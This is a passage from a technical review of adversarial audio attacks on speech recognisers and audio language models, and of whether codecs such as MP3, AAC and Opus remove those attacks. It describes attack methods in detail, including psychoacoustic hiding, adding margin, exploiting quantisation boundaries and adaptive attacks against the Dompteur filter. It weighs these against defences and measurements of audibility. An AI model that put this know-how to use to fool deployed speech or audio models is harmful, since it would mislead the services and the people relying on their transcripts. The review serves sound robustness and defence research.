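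If 90% of the coefficients instead lie near the middle of the dead zone, only 1,000 can still respond, and their summed shift averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 9.5. This loss is systematic, and random variation can't plausibly make up for it. To bring the sum back to 1,000, the attacker would have to change each responsive coefficient by 1 instead of 0.1. Even if the attacker changed only those coefficients, the perturbation would have ten times its original power, making it 10 decibels louder.

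### Two measures of survival

To measure how much of a perturbation comes through a codec C, one can compress both the original clip and the altered clip, decode them, and take the difference:

δ′ = C(x + δ) − C(x),

where x and δ now stand for the whole lists of values. Cosine similarity measures how far δ′ points in the same direction as δ:

cosine similarity = (δ · δ′) / (‖δ‖ ‖δ′‖).

It is 1 if the two have the same shape, whatever their size, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The magnitude ratio compares their sizes:

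magnitude ratio = ‖δ′‖ / ‖δ‖.

Here ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. In the worked example, the two measures come out as follows.

| | Carrier spread evenly over the steps | 90% of coefficients near the middle of the dead zone |
|---|---|---|
| Summed shift (1,000 before compression) | 1,000 ± 30 | 100 ± 9.5 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Magnitude ratio | 3.2 | 1.0 |
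| Product of the two measures | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Either measure can mislead when used alone. When most coefficients fall in the dead zone, the magnitude ratio is 1.0 even though the perturbation has lost nine-tenths of its effect. The evenly spread carrier keeps its whole effect, but its cosine similarity is only 0.32 because rounding noise makes δ′ larger. On average, that noise does not push the model in either direction. The product of the two measures equals (δ · δ′)/‖δ‖², the share of the original perturbation that δ′ still contains, and it matches the summed shift in both cases.

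Roh and colleagues report both measures for perturbations passed through Opus. At 16 kbps, the cosine similarity was about 0.76 below 400 Hz and 0.3 above 4 kHz. Anyone repeating such a measurement has to align the clips in time first, because codecs add delay. At 16,000 samples a second, a misalignment of eight samples inverts a 1 kHz component and changes its cosine similarity from 1 to −1.

### The margin

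Whether a surviving perturbation still fools the model depends on how far it had pushed the model past its decision boundary, the point where the output changes. Suppose the model adds up the coefficients into a score and gives the attacker's output when the score passes a threshold. The margin m is how far the altered clip's score is past that threshold before compression.

The model receives the decoded clip, so the rounding error in the whole clip affects the score. For a carrier spread evenly over the steps, the error in each coefficient is equally likely to take any value from −Δ/2 to Δ/2, which gives it a variance of Δ²/12. Over 10,000 coefficients with a step of 1, the errors add up to a total with a standard deviation of about 29. The attack still works after compression with probability

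P = Φ(m/29),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

An attacker who searches for the smallest working perturbation ends up with a margin near zero, so rounding undoes the attack about half the time. In this idealised case, a margin of 29 raises the chance of success to 84%, 58 to 98%, and 87 to 99.9%. If the attack needed a shift of 1,000 to reach the threshold, adding a margin of 87 would make the perturbation less than 10% larger.

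A perturbation that must produce an exact sentence is much more fragile than one that only has to change a yes to a no, and it needs a larger margin, because it depends on many decisions. Suppose the target has 20 letters and the model classifies each one separately, with independent noise. With no margin, all 20 survive about once in a million attempts. With a margin of one standard deviation on each letter the chance is 3%, with two it is 63%, and with three it is 97%.

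The loss that the attacker minimises affects how much margin remains. Carlini and Wagner first used the negative log probability of the whole target phrase, which keeps falling as the model assigns more probability to letters that already match the target. They then tried a loss that stops falling for a letter once it is the most probable one in its short stretch of sound. This reduced the average perturbation from −31 to −38 decibels, but the loss no longer rewarded a margin. The quieter perturbations worked reliably only with a simple decoding method that takes the most probable letter at each moment. When DeepSpeech used a more thorough search over whole phrases, the transcript was often close to the target but not identical. Adding enough margin to withstand random noise made Carlini and Wagner's perturbations about 10 decibels louder.

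Making a perturbation slightly stronger than necessary does little to offset a systematic loss. If 90% of the coefficients lie near the middle of the dead zone, an attack that needs a shift of 1,000 achieves only 100, and a 10% larger perturbation makes no practical difference. To survive, a perturbation has to be spread over many coefficients that the codec quantises finely, and it has to push the model past the decision boundary by several times the rounding noise.

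Roh and colleagues measured how far AAC moved a model's internal features for an altered clip, and divided this by how far the attack had moved them from those of the clean clip. For Qwen2-Audio with speech carriers, the ratio was about 0.10 at 96 kbps, and the attack succeeded at most 2% of the time, down from 88% without compression. For Qwen2.5-Omni, another open audio language model, the ratio was 0.093 at 64 kbps, and the attack still succeeded 54% of the time. A codec can therefore defeat an attack by moving the features only about a tenth as far as the attack did, as expected if the margin is thin. However, the small gap between 0.093 and 0.10 does not establish a threshold, particularly across two different models. The ratio also ignores direction, and a small movement towards the decision boundary harms an attack more than a large one parallel to it.

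### Where the assumptions break

The calculation treats the coefficients as independent, but in real sound neighbouring coefficients and successive blocks are correlated. This matters less when the steps are fine. For Gaussian inputs with a standard deviation of one step, Widrow and colleagues found that a 99% correlation between two inputs leaves a correlation of only about 1% between their rounding errors. For simple sounds such as steady tones, the errors can remain strongly correlated, as in Lipshitz and colleagues' simulation. Correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the result less certain. If the 10,000 coefficients crossed boundaries together in groups of 100, the standard deviation would be 300 instead of 30.

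The perturbation must also be unrelated to the carrier's position between levels. This assumption is reasonable for an attacker who ignores the codec, because the gradient contains no information about where the boundaries lie. An attacker who knows the boundaries could change only the 1,000 coefficients just below a boundary, and get the full shift of 1,000 with a tenth of the perturbation's power. Such a perturbation would depend on predicting the encoder's step sizes exactly, so a different bitrate could ruin it.

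The calculation assumes that the score is linear, so a given change to a coefficient has the same effect on the score wherever the clip has moved. This assumption fails for targeted attacks on speech, which is why the single gradient steps that Carlini and Wagner tried did not reach the target text. In the worked example, the rounding error in a typical coefficient is about three times the size of the perturbation, so the codec moves the clip further than the attacker did, and the linear approximation may no longer hold for the decoded clip. This probably hurts the attacker more often than it helps, since the attacker chose the perturbation based on how the model responds at a different point.

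The calculation also assumes that the encoder makes the same decisions for the altered clip as for the original. A perturbation adds detail that takes bits to store. At a constant bitrate, the encoder may therefore enlarge the step for the whole block, which moves more coefficients towards the middle of the dead zone. Even a small change in the step changes all the levels, so the rounding errors of the two clips become nearly unrelated and the standard deviation of the summed shift rises from 30 to about 41. The average shift stays at about 1,000 where the carrier is spread over several steps.

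The calculation fits Opus less well than MP3 and AAC. Opus's SILK layer predicts each sample from earlier decoded ones, so a rounding error in one sample carries over into those that follow. Its CELT layer codes the shape of a band as pulses, and a tiny change can move a pulse from one coefficient to another.

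## The conflict between being inaudible and surviving compression

An attacker can make a perturbation inaudible by putting it where a louder sound masks it. MP3 and AAC encoders save bits by rounding coarsely in the same places. Attacks that rely on masking should therefore be especially vulnerable to these codecs, though how vulnerable depends on the bitrate.

### Putting the masking threshold into the search

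The usual bound ε limits the change to every sample equally, whether it falls in a pause or a loud vowel. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) instead set the limit using the masking thresholds from MP3's hearing model. They attacked Kaldi, an open speech recogniser in which a neural network scores the possible speech sounds and a statistical model assembles them into words.

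For each time t and frequency k, let H be the carrier's masking threshold and D the level of the perturbation, both in decibels. The room left for the perturbation is

r(t,k) = max(H(t,k) − D(t,k) + λ, 0),

where λ is an allowance for exceeding the threshold. At every step of the search, Schönherr and colleagues scaled r to between 0 and 1 and multiplied the gradient by it. The search therefore changes the sound most where there is most room, and stops adding to it where the room has run out. They also multiplied the gradient by a fixed factor that favours times and frequencies with high thresholds.

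Limiting the perturbation with hearing thresholds made the attack harder. In a test on 72 speech clips with a fixed number of steps, the search without thresholds reached a 2% word error rate against the target text, and the perturbation exceeded the threshold by 10 decibels on average. With an allowance of 40 decibels, the error rate was 11% and the average excess was 6.5 decibels. With no allowance, the excess fell to 3 decibels, but the error rate rose to 138%, so most attacks failed. When Schönherr and colleagues let the search run up to ten times as long, 91% to 98% of attempts succeeded, depending on the carrier and the allowance.

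Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, put the threshold into the loss. Their target was Lingvo, a recogniser that uses a single neural network to turn sound into text. They minimised

L = L_net + α · mean over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0),

where L_net is small when the model outputs the target text, p(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k, θ(k) is the masking threshold there, and α balances the two terms. A component 3 decibels above the threshold adds to the loss, while one below it adds nothing. The search began with an ordinary small perturbation, then dropped the limit on sample size and reduced the combined loss. It succeeded on all 1,000 clips tested, each with a full sentence as its target.

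The second term is zero everywhere below the threshold, so minimizing it does not make the perturbation any quieter than that. The perturbation can end up just below the threshold, much louder than a listener would guess.

### What listeners heard

Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people to transcribe original and altered recordings. The listeners' word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions, and nobody picked out the hidden text. In a separate test of sound quality, 27 listeners rated the attacks that used thresholds clearly above those that didn't, but they usually rated the originals higher than both, so the perturbations were audible but unobtrusive.

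Qin and colleagues' perturbations came closer to being inaudible than Carlini and Wagner's in a test with 77 listeners recruited online. When listeners heard one clip at a time, they reported background noise in 23% of Qin's altered clips and 19% of the clean ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. They reported it in 66% of the clips altered with Carlini and Wagner's method. Direct comparison made Qin's changes easier to hear. When listeners heard a clean clip and its altered version, they chose the clean one as more natural 66% of the time (guessing would give 50%). They judged such pairs identical 76% of the time, compared with 85% for pairs that really were identical.

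### The argument that MP3 should remove these attacks

Both studies sent the altered clips to the recogniser without compression. Schönherr and colleagues suggested MP3 encoding as a very simple way for a defence to take human hearing into account. They reported, without figures, that encoding some of their examples garbled the target text but did not restore the original transcription. They expected that training a recogniser on MP3 audio would only move its weakness into the audible part of the sound.

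Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020), in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*, credit them with the stronger hypothesis that MP3 might remove exactly the inaudible ranges in which the perturbation lies. Their own experiment does not test this, because they did not try to hide the perturbations, most of which were louder than the speech.

The hypothesis is plausible because the attacker and the encoder use similar thresholds, the attacker to limit the perturbation and the encoder to limit the rounding error. However, MP3 rounds masked sounds rather than deleting them, so the outcome depends on how much rounding error the encoder introduces.

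### One band at two bitrates

In an invented example, one band has a masking threshold of 45 decibels and a perturbation at 40, so a listener cannot hear the perturbation. At a low bitrate, the encoder adds rounding noise at 45 decibels, the most the threshold allows. At a high bitrate, it has enough bits to round more finely and adds noise at only 30 decibels. For the quantiser described earlier, rounding noise has a typical size of Δ/√12, so the step Δ is about 3.5 times as large as the noise.

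| | Low bitrate | High bitrate |
|---|---|---|
| Masking threshold | 45 dB | 45 dB |
| Perturbation | 40 dB | 40 dB |
| Codec noise | 45 dB | 30 dB |
| Power of the perturbation relative to the noise | about one third | ten times |
| Size of the perturbation in quantisation steps | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Level needed for ten times the noise's power | 55 dB (audible) | 40 dB (inaudible) |

At the low bitrate, the noise drowns out the perturbation, and only about one coefficient in six changes. At the high bitrate, about nine in ten change, and the perturbation survives almost intact. To stand out from the noise as clearly at the low bitrate as it does at the high one, the perturbation would have to be 15 decibels louder, or 10 decibels above the masking threshold. The conflict between being inaudible and surviving compression is therefore severe at low bitrates and may disappear at high ones.

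A perturbation below the quantisation noise can still affect the model, depending on the carrier. Suppose the carrier in this band is at 60 decibels. Its coefficients then spread over more than one quantisation step, so the perturbation survives rounding on average, even at the low bitrate. Over 100 coefficients that all push the model the same way, the perturbation adds up to about 16 steps and the rounding noise to about 3, so an attack with some margin could survive.

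Now suppose that the carrier in the band is only at 35 decibels, and that a loud sound in a neighbouring band raises the threshold to 45. Carrier and perturbation together reach about 41 decibels. The encoder can round every coefficient in the band to zero, because the resulting error of 41 decibels is below the threshold. Doing so removes the entire perturbation, however many coefficients it covered. The hypothesis holds best in faint bands like this one, where the masking sound is in another part of the spectrum.

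This conflict applies less directly to Opus. Its music layer does not calculate a masking threshold for each frame, so it may round a masked perturbation more or less finely than an MP3 encoder would.

Neither Schönherr and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues varied the bitrate in their experiments, but Qin and colleagues did measure how audible perturbations became when they were made to survive room echo. None of their masked perturbations worked in simulations of the echoes in 100 rooms. When they included random rooms in the search and dropped the masking term, more than 60% worked, but every listener heard noise in them. When they combined masking with random rooms, about 50% worked and 83% of listeners reported noise, compared with 6% for clean clips in the same test. Making the perturbations robust to echo therefore removed most of the benefit of masking, but echo changes sound differently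 from quantisation, so these figures do not predict the effect of a codec.

### Dompteur: removing inaudible sound and retraining the recogniser

*Imperio* (2019), a study of attacks played through loudspeakers, suggested recognising speech from only the perceptible parts of a recording. In *Dompteur* (2021), Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues built such a system on Kaldi. They did not expect to prevent every attack, so they aimed to make the successful ones audible.

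Dompteur splits the sound into short overlapping stretches and calculates the strength of each frequency in them. It sets a component to zero if its level is no higher than H + Φ, where H is the hearing threshold from the MPEG-1 model and Φ sets the strength of the filter in decibels. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7 kHz. The remaining components pass unchanged. Unlike an MP3 encoder, Dompteur deletes sounds below the threshold. It also does no rounding, so a perturbation at the same frequency as a loud part of the carrier can pass through intact.

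An operator who only puts the hearing filter in front of an existing recogniser would lose more accuracy than one who also retrains the recogniser on filtered speech. Unmodified Kaldi had a word error rate of 5.90% on ordinary test recordings and 8.74% after the filter at Φ = 0, so it had been using sound that people supposedly cannot hear. After Eisenhofer and colleagues trained the recogniser from scratch on filtered speech, the error rate was 6.10%.

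Schönherr's original attack, which hides below the threshold, produced no working examples against Dompteur. The Dompteur paper then made the attack adaptive by including both filters in the search. The goal was to make the recogniser output one chosen sentence for each of 50 speech clips, and the paper kept the quietest successful perturbation for each clip from several runs. The table gives the segmental SNR of these perturbations, which averages the SNR in decibels over 16-millisecond stretches.

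| Recogniser and attack | Successes out of 50 | Mean segmental SNR of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi, ordinary attack | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Unmodified Kaldi, attack hidden below the threshold | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0, adaptive attack | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 3 | 50 | 0.9 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.6 dB |
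| Dompteur, Φ = 13 | 2 | −13.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | – |

Removing only what lies below the threshold of hearing (Φ = 0) stopped no attacks, but it made the perturbations about 5 decibels louder than the hidden ones against unmodified Kaldi. Stronger filters, which also delete quiet sounds that people can hear, had larger effects. 46 attacks still worked at Φ = 6, but the perturbation had more power than the speech. None worked at Φ = 14, and the error rate on ordinary speech rose to 7.83%, about a third more errors than unmodified Kaldi makes.

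According to the paper's headline figure, Dompteur forces an attacker to add 24.33 decibels of noise. This is the difference in noise between the hidden attack on Kaldi and the attack at Φ = 12, where the average covers only two successful attacks. The increase of about 13 decibels at Φ = 6 is more representative, because most attacks still worked at that setting.

With music instead of speech as the carrier, all 50 attacks worked at Φ = 0. Their mean SNR was 26.4 decibels, so the perturbations were slightly quieter than in the ordinary attack on unmodified Kaldi. A filter set at the threshold of hearing (Φ = 0) offered no visible protection when the attacker could choose music. At Φ = 12, only three attacks worked and the mean SNR fell to 1.9 decibels.

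The attack method may also partly explain the failures at high settings. Eisenhofer and colleagues set the gradient to zero for any component that the filter removed, so the search had no direct information about how to make that component loud enough to pass. They report that the search had converged, but they also say that other clips or new attack strategies might succeed.

In a listening test, 355 people rated clean clips, attacks on Kaldi and attacks on three versions of Dompteur. The authors conclude that Dompteur makes attacks clearly noticeable. Their main significance test only weakly supports this, because it covers all versions together, including the clean original and one they had deliberately made noisy. The negative SNRs are better evidence. An audible attack still works, though, and audibility helps only if someone is listening, so a service that transcribes voicemail overnight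 gains little from it.

### The same rule in watermarking

Watermark designers have faced the same conflict, because a watermark must stay hidden but remain detectable after compression and deliberate attempts to remove it. Cox, Kilian and colleagues (1996), in *A secure, robust watermark for multimedia*, argue that a robust watermark must be in the perceptually significant components of a signal. The patent *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data* applies the same rule to audio, images and video. A codec has to preserve the perceptually significant components to keep a recording sounding right, and damaging them to remove the watermark also damages the recording.

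Changes to significant components are also the easiest to hear. Spread-spectrum watermarking avoids this problem by making small changes to many components, and a detector that knows the pattern adds up the evidence across them. In the example above, this is a 40-decibel perturbation under a 60-decibel carrier, where the individual changes are lost in the rounding noise but their sum is still detectable.

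Attackers have less freedom than watermark designers, who choose both the pattern and the detector. An attacker has to use whatever the speech recogniser responds to. Schönherr and colleagues note that this limits the choice of frequencies, because the information has to be in the ranges on which the recogniser was trained. Making a recogniser output a chosen sentence may also take large changes to the audio, whereas a watermark detector may only have to decide whether one known pattern is present.

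### AudioShield: changing the voice itself

*Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents AudioShield, a tool that uses adversarial audio to protect people on calls from automatic transcription by an eavesdropper. AudioShield uses a neural encoder to turn speech into an array of numbers called a latent, adds a precomputed perturbation to the latent, and decodes the result back into speech. The same perturbation works for any speaker and sentence, so the tool can process a live call with a delay of about 0.4 seconds.

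AudioShield does not use a masking threshold. Its decoder regenerates the whole voice, so the perturbation changes the audible speech instead of being masked by it. In the main tests, between 78% and 91% of clips succeeded against the transcription services of Google, Amazon, iFlytek and Alibaba, although the perturbation was computed on a different recogniser. A clip counted as a success if at least half the characters in its transcript were wrong, which is a much easier goal than making the service output a chosen sentence.

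The protection lowers sound quality. On NISQA, an automatic estimate of speech quality from 1 to 5, the protected clips scored 2.45 and clean speech about 4. Listeners rated the protected clips 2.9 out of 5, well above the 1.2 to 1.6 for three earlier methods. The 2026 attack by Roh and colleagues, which also changes a latent, lowers sound quality somewhat too.

The perturbation's effect does not seem to depend on high frequencies. When Jin and colleagues tested a countermeasure that reduced the audio to 10,000 samples a second, which removes everything above 5 kHz, between 82% and 91% of clips still defeated each of the four services. Losing the high frequencies may itself have caused some of the errors, since the rate for Amazon rose from 78% to 91%.

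The evidence about real calls comes from a case study with Zoom. A loudspeaker played speech to a laptop, which applied AudioShield and sent the result over Zoom to a second laptop. The protection worked in 80% of cases, with an average character error rate of 67%, and 36 listeners rated the sound at 3.6 out of 5. In an earlier comparable test without Zoom, using ten clips, the success rate was 87.5%. The perturbation evidently survived Zoom's processing, but the case study does not report the codec or bitrate. It also does not report the error rate for unprotected speech sent over the same connection, so some of the errors may have come from the call itself.

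## Compression against attackers who do not expect it

The idea of using compression as a defence came from work on images. JPEG discards detail that people barely see and also weakens small adversarial changes to pictures. Some of the researchers who had shown this then tried compression on speech. Their experiment and the others in this section test non-adaptive attacks.

### A complete success by one measure

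In *ADAGIO*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) attacked DeepSpeech with Carlini and Wagner's method. They took 100 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings, and made five altered versions of each, each meant to be transcribed as a different phrase. They then compressed all 500 with MP3 and, separately, with AMR, a mobile telephone codec. The word error rates in the table compare the transcript with what the speaker said.

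| Compression | Word error rate, ordinary speech | Word error rate, attacked speech | Attacks that produced the exact target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 128.7% | 92.45% |
| AMR | 48.8% | 66.6% | 0% |
| MP3 | 40.0% | 78.0% | 0% |

No clip still produced its target phrase after either codec. However, this measure counts an attack as a failure if a single letter is wrong, and Das and colleagues do not report how close the new transcripts came to the targets. Compression also did not restore the speaker's own words. After MP3, the word error rate for attacked speech was still 78%, almost twice the rate for ordinary speech through the same codec.

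AMR undid more of the damage than MP3 but raised the error rate on ordinary speech by 12 points, compared with 3 for MP3. The original form of AMR carries nothing above 4 kHz, which may explain both effects, but Das and colleagues don't say which variant they used or give any bitrates. They left out adaptive attacks because they considered them "prohibitively slow", a judgement about computing time in 2018 that doesn't show such attacks would fail.

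Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2019) ran the same kind of attack on a larger scale in *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Cloud-aided Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They compressed 4,070 altered clips, mainly to detect attacks, using MP3 at 64, 96 and 128 kbps and G.729, an 8 kbps telephone codec.

### A partial repair

Andronic and colleagues used a much cruder method to attack a different recogniser, which they built with ESPnet, an open toolkit for neural speech recognition. They trained it on the English part of VoxForge, about 130 hours of short sentences recorded by volunteers. They chose VoxForge because it is available uncompressed.

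Andronic and colleagues used an untargeted, single-step attack. The recogniser's input features are the logarithms of the energy in 80 frequency bands for each short stretch of sound. They computed the gradient for every feature and moved each one by the same amount in the direction that made the transcript worse. An MP3 encoder needs sound, so they then converted the altered features back into audio. The features contain no phase information, and estimating it left easily audible artefacts. On unaltered speech, the conversion added only 1.3 points to the character error rate.

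They compressed the resulting audio at 24 kbps with LAME, a widely used MP3 encoder. They also trained three more recognisers on MP3 versions of the speech and computed a new attack against each. The table gives character error rates. Each recogniser was tested on speech in the format it was trained on.

| Recogniser trained on | Ordinary speech | Adversarial audio | Adversarial audio after 24 kbps MP3 |
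|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed speech | 17.8% | 62.2% | 57.4% |
| 128 kbps MP3 | 18.8% | 64.0% | 58.4% |
| 64 kbps MP3 | 18.6% | 63.1% | 56.5% |
| 24 kbps MP3 | 20.2% | 60.5% | 55.3% |

For the recogniser trained on uncompressed speech, the attack added 44.4 points to the error rate and MP3 removed 4.8 of them. Andronic and colleagues report a relative reduction of 18.58%, but they measure it from the 70.5% error rate on the altered features. Most of that reduction came from converting the features to audio, before any compression. Their abstract presents MP3 as effective against adversarial noise, but about nine-tenths of the added error remained after compression. Training on MP3 speech made little difference to how vulnerable the recognisers were.

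Even the 4.8 points overstate the repair. *MP3 Compression as a Means to Improve Robustness against Adversarial Noise* (Andronic, 2020), a master's thesis on the same experiments, breaks the errors down by type. The table gives them per 100 characters of the correct text.

| | Wrong characters | Missing characters | Inserted characters | Characters right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 8.6 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 86.1 |
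| Adversarial audio | 29.4 | 8.7 | 24.4 | 61.9 |
| After MP3 | 28.8 | 9.7 | 19.1 | 61.5 |

The last column, which is 100 minus the wrong and missing characters, did not rise after compression. The whole improvement came from the recogniser inserting fewer spurious letters. The recogniser got about 21 in 100 words right before MP3 and 22 after, compared with 63 for ordinary speech.

Andronic also tested adversarial audio on recognisers other than the one it was made for. Audio made from the 64 kbps speech caused a character error rate of 62.2% on its intended recogniser and 50.7% on the recogniser trained on uncompressed speech. MP3 compression lowered the second figure to 46.5%, so changing the recogniser reduced the error rate by more than twice as much as compression did. Andronic attributes the drop from 62.2% to 50.7% to mismatched audio formats. A simpler explanation is that the perturbations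 were made for another model and transferred imperfectly.

Andronic also argues that MP3 removes adversarial noise because most of the adversarial clips had a negative SNR before compression and a positive one afterwards. Her significance test (p = 0.039) compares the bars of two histograms, not each clip with its own compressed version. She also mentions turning the volume down to 70% before encoding the speech collection. If she did the same with the adversarial clips, that alone would have cut the noise power by about 3 decibels. She acknowledges that the conversion to audio was crude, that she ran no significance tests on the error rates, and that an attacker who knew about the MP3 step could plan for it.

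### What compression costs people with noisy recordings

As a control, Andronic and colleagues also compressed test speech with ordinary noise added. They used white noise (an even hiss), pink noise (deeper), brown noise (deeper still) and the babble of many voices. The table shows character error rates before and after 24 kbps MP3 compression for the recogniser trained on uncompressed speech.

| Added noise | SNR of 30 dB | SNR of 10 dB |
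|---|---|---|
| White | 19.1% → 29.1% | 32.7% → 51.2% |
| Pink | 18.5% → 26.9% | 29.1% → 42.5% |
| Brown | 17.9% → 25.3% | 19.7% → 29.0% |
| Babble | 18.3% → 25.8% | 35.8% → 48.2% |

MP3 made every one of these recordings harder to transcribe. Brown noise at 30 decibels had almost no effect before compression, so the increase of about 7 points in that row is roughly what the codec adds to nearly clean speech. With white noise at 10 decibels, a tenth of the speech's power, the codec adds 18.5 points.

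Andronic and colleagues conclude that MP3 reduces adversarial noise and no other kind. The fairest comparison is with ordinary noise that does equal harm to begin with. White noise at −5 decibels gave an error rate of 66.2%, close to the 62.2% of the adversarial audio, and MP3 raised it to 78.7%. The two kinds of noise do behave differently, then. One likely reason is that an adversarial perturbation depends on many small changes pushing the recogniser the same way. Rounding disturbs that pattern, and here the gain slightly outweighed the damage to the speech. Ordinary noise has no such pattern to disturb, so only the damage is left. (The control is not perfect, because the adversarial clips had also gone through the conversion from features to audio and the noisy ones had not.)

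It is less certain why noise makes the codec more harmful. Andronic suggests that the encoder removes parts of the speech along with the noise. The bit budget probably matters as well, since white noise fills every band and leaves fewer bits for the speech. The recogniser's features may magnify the harm. When an encoder rounds a whole band to zero, a listener may not notice, but the logarithm of the band's energy falls to an extreme value that was rare in the recogniser's training data.

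This compression was not harsh by the standards of human listening. VoxForge is mono at 16,000 samples a second, so 24 kbps gives 1.5 bits per sample, a little more than MP3 has at the bitrate where it works best. A bitrate that satisfies listeners may therefore still reduce a recogniser's accuracy.

An operator who controls the recogniser can recover part of the accuracy lost to compression by retraining it on compressed speech, but one who sends audio to someone else's recogniser cannot. The version trained on 24 kbps MP3 had an error rate of 20.2% on ordinary compressed speech, only 2.4 points worse than the original recogniser on uncompressed speech. However, Andronic reports that compression raised the error rates of all four recognisers on noisy speech.

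Because this attack only tries to cause errors, the harm from the attack and the harm from the codec can both be measured in character errors. Per 100 characters, MP3 removed 4.8 errors on an attacked clip and added 18.5 on a clip with white noise at 10 decibels. It would therefore have reduced total errors only if attacked clips outnumbered such noisy clips by almost four to one, and few services face that mixture. Compression is easier to justify against a targeted attack, where a single chosen command can do more harm than many misspelt words, and where the codec in Das and colleagues' experiment stopped every attempt.

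### Perturbations that protect a CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a test that a website uses to keep out automated programs. The audio version, meant for people who cannot see a picture puzzle, asks the visitor to type the words in a recording. Programs can now do this with a speech recogniser, so Hossen and Hei (2022), in *aaeCAPTCHA*, added adversarial perturbations to the recordings to make recognisers fail. This reverses the usual roles, since the website makes the perturbation and the program trying to get in uses compression to remove it.

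Hossen and Hei altered 500 short clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, to make DeepSpeech's transcripts as wrong as possible. A program solved a clip if it transcribed the clip without errors. They call their tests adaptive because the program's owner knows about the perturbations, but their attack on DeepSpeech was non-adaptive in the sense used here because they computed it without any codec.

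| Compression | Word error rate | Clips solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 111.9% | 0% |
| MP3 | 99.1% | 0% |
| Speex | 104.1% | 0% |
| Opus | 105.8% | 0% |
| AAC | 107.1% | 0% |

Without the perturbation, DeepSpeech had a word error rate of 6.6% on these clips and solved 66% of them. MP3 did slightly better than the other three codecs, including the older speech codec Speex, but none of the four came close to making the clips readable. Hossen and Hei give no bitrates with these results, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the formats compare.

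They also report an SNR after compression of 13.4 decibels for MP3 and about −3 for the other three codecs. The −3 figures are more likely to come from a delay than from severe distortion. An SNR of −3 decibels means that the error has twice the power of the speech, which is also what results from subtracting one signal from another of equal power when the two are uncorrelated. Comparing a recording with a slightly shifted copy of itself can give much the same result. Zhang and colleagues obtained −2.8 decibels even when they compared clean clips with compressed versions of the same clips. The figures therefore do not show that Opus, AAC and Speex damaged the sound more than MP3 did.

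Hossen and Hei made their perturbations for DeepSpeech. Other recognisers resisted them better even without compression, and MP3 helped most of these a little. It lowered the word error rate of five open recognisers by 5 to 9 points, and the share of clips solved by Jasper, the best of the five, rose from 4.4% to 5.0%. But with MP3, the error rate of Google's commercial service rose from 35% to 51%, and the share of clips it solved fell from 17.6% to 4.0%. Presumably Google's recogniser already coped with much of the perturbation, so the compression did more harm than good.

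Rounding each 16-bit sample to the nearest multiple of 1,024, a simpler method than MP3, worked better on most of these recognisers. It cut Jasper's error rate from 56% to 31% and allowed Jasper to solve 16.4% of the clips. Some of the perturbation could therefore be removed, but MP3 at the setting tested did so poorly.

Das and colleagues attacked the same recogniser, and compression stopped their attack completely. Much of the contrast is explained by the attacks' different aims, since theirs had to produce a whole chosen sentence, while a CAPTCHA works if the recogniser gets one word wrong. Many of their clips would have met the CAPTCHA's standard even after compression, because the word error rate was still 67% or more.

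The CAPTCHA perturbations also had a larger margin. Hossen and Hei's search kept pushing the transcript further from the correct one for a fixed number of steps, rather than looking for the smallest change that worked, and it did not favor quieter perturbations within the bound. The result had an SNR of 15.9 decibels, meaning the perturbation had 2.6% of the speech's power. People could hear it, and it made the recordings harder to solve. In a test with 100 recruits, they solved 85% of the unaltered recordings and 74% of the altered ones. This method suits a website, whose visitors only need to make out the words, but not an attacker who wants to go unnoticed.

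### Sound-event classifiers and very quiet perturbations

Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler (2019), in *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, tested much quieter attacks on five neural networks that sort recordings into 41 classes, such as cello, fireworks or jangling keys. They used four standard attacks, some aimed at a chosen class and others at any wrong one. The mean SNR was between 50 and 56 decibels, so the perturbation had at most a hundred-thousandth of the recording's power.

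The table shows what happened to clips that had fooled a classifier, averaged over all networks and attacks. The last column gives the drawback, which is the share of unaltered recordings whose label changed after the same treatment.

| Treatment | Attack still works | Correct label restored | Another wrong label | Unaltered clips that changed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 48 kbps | 45.0% | 50.2% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
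| MP3, 128 kbps | 83.7% | 15.7% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| MP3, 320 kbps | 91.6% | 8.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| White noise, SNR 40 dB | 31.7% | 63.7% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| White noise, SNR 20 dB | 3.4% | 73.7% | 22.9% | 13.3% |

This comparison is the clearest evidence in these studies for the effect of bitrate, because only the bitrate changed. At 128 kbps, five out of six attacks survived, although the perturbations were extremely faint and nobody had designed them to survive MP3. An operator therefore could not rely on ordinary high-quality uploads to remove such attacks.

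White noise at 40 decibels left fewer attacks working, restored more correct labels and disturbed fewer ordinary recordings than MP3 at 48 kbps. It also takes much less computation to apply. The noise had at least ten times the power of the perturbation but only a ten-thousandth of the recording's power. It reached all frequencies equally, whereas MP3 adds little error where it rounds finely.

The effect of MP3 differed greatly between networks. One of the five took the raw waveform as its input, and for that network, MP3 at 48 kbps restored 97% of the labels and left fewer than 2% of the attacks working. On the other four, an average of about 56% of attacks survived, with each network weighted equally. Removing everything above 10 kHz from the raw-waveform network's input worked just as well as MP3. The perturbations against it evidently depended on high frequencies, which an MP3 encoder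 is likely to discard at a low bitrate.

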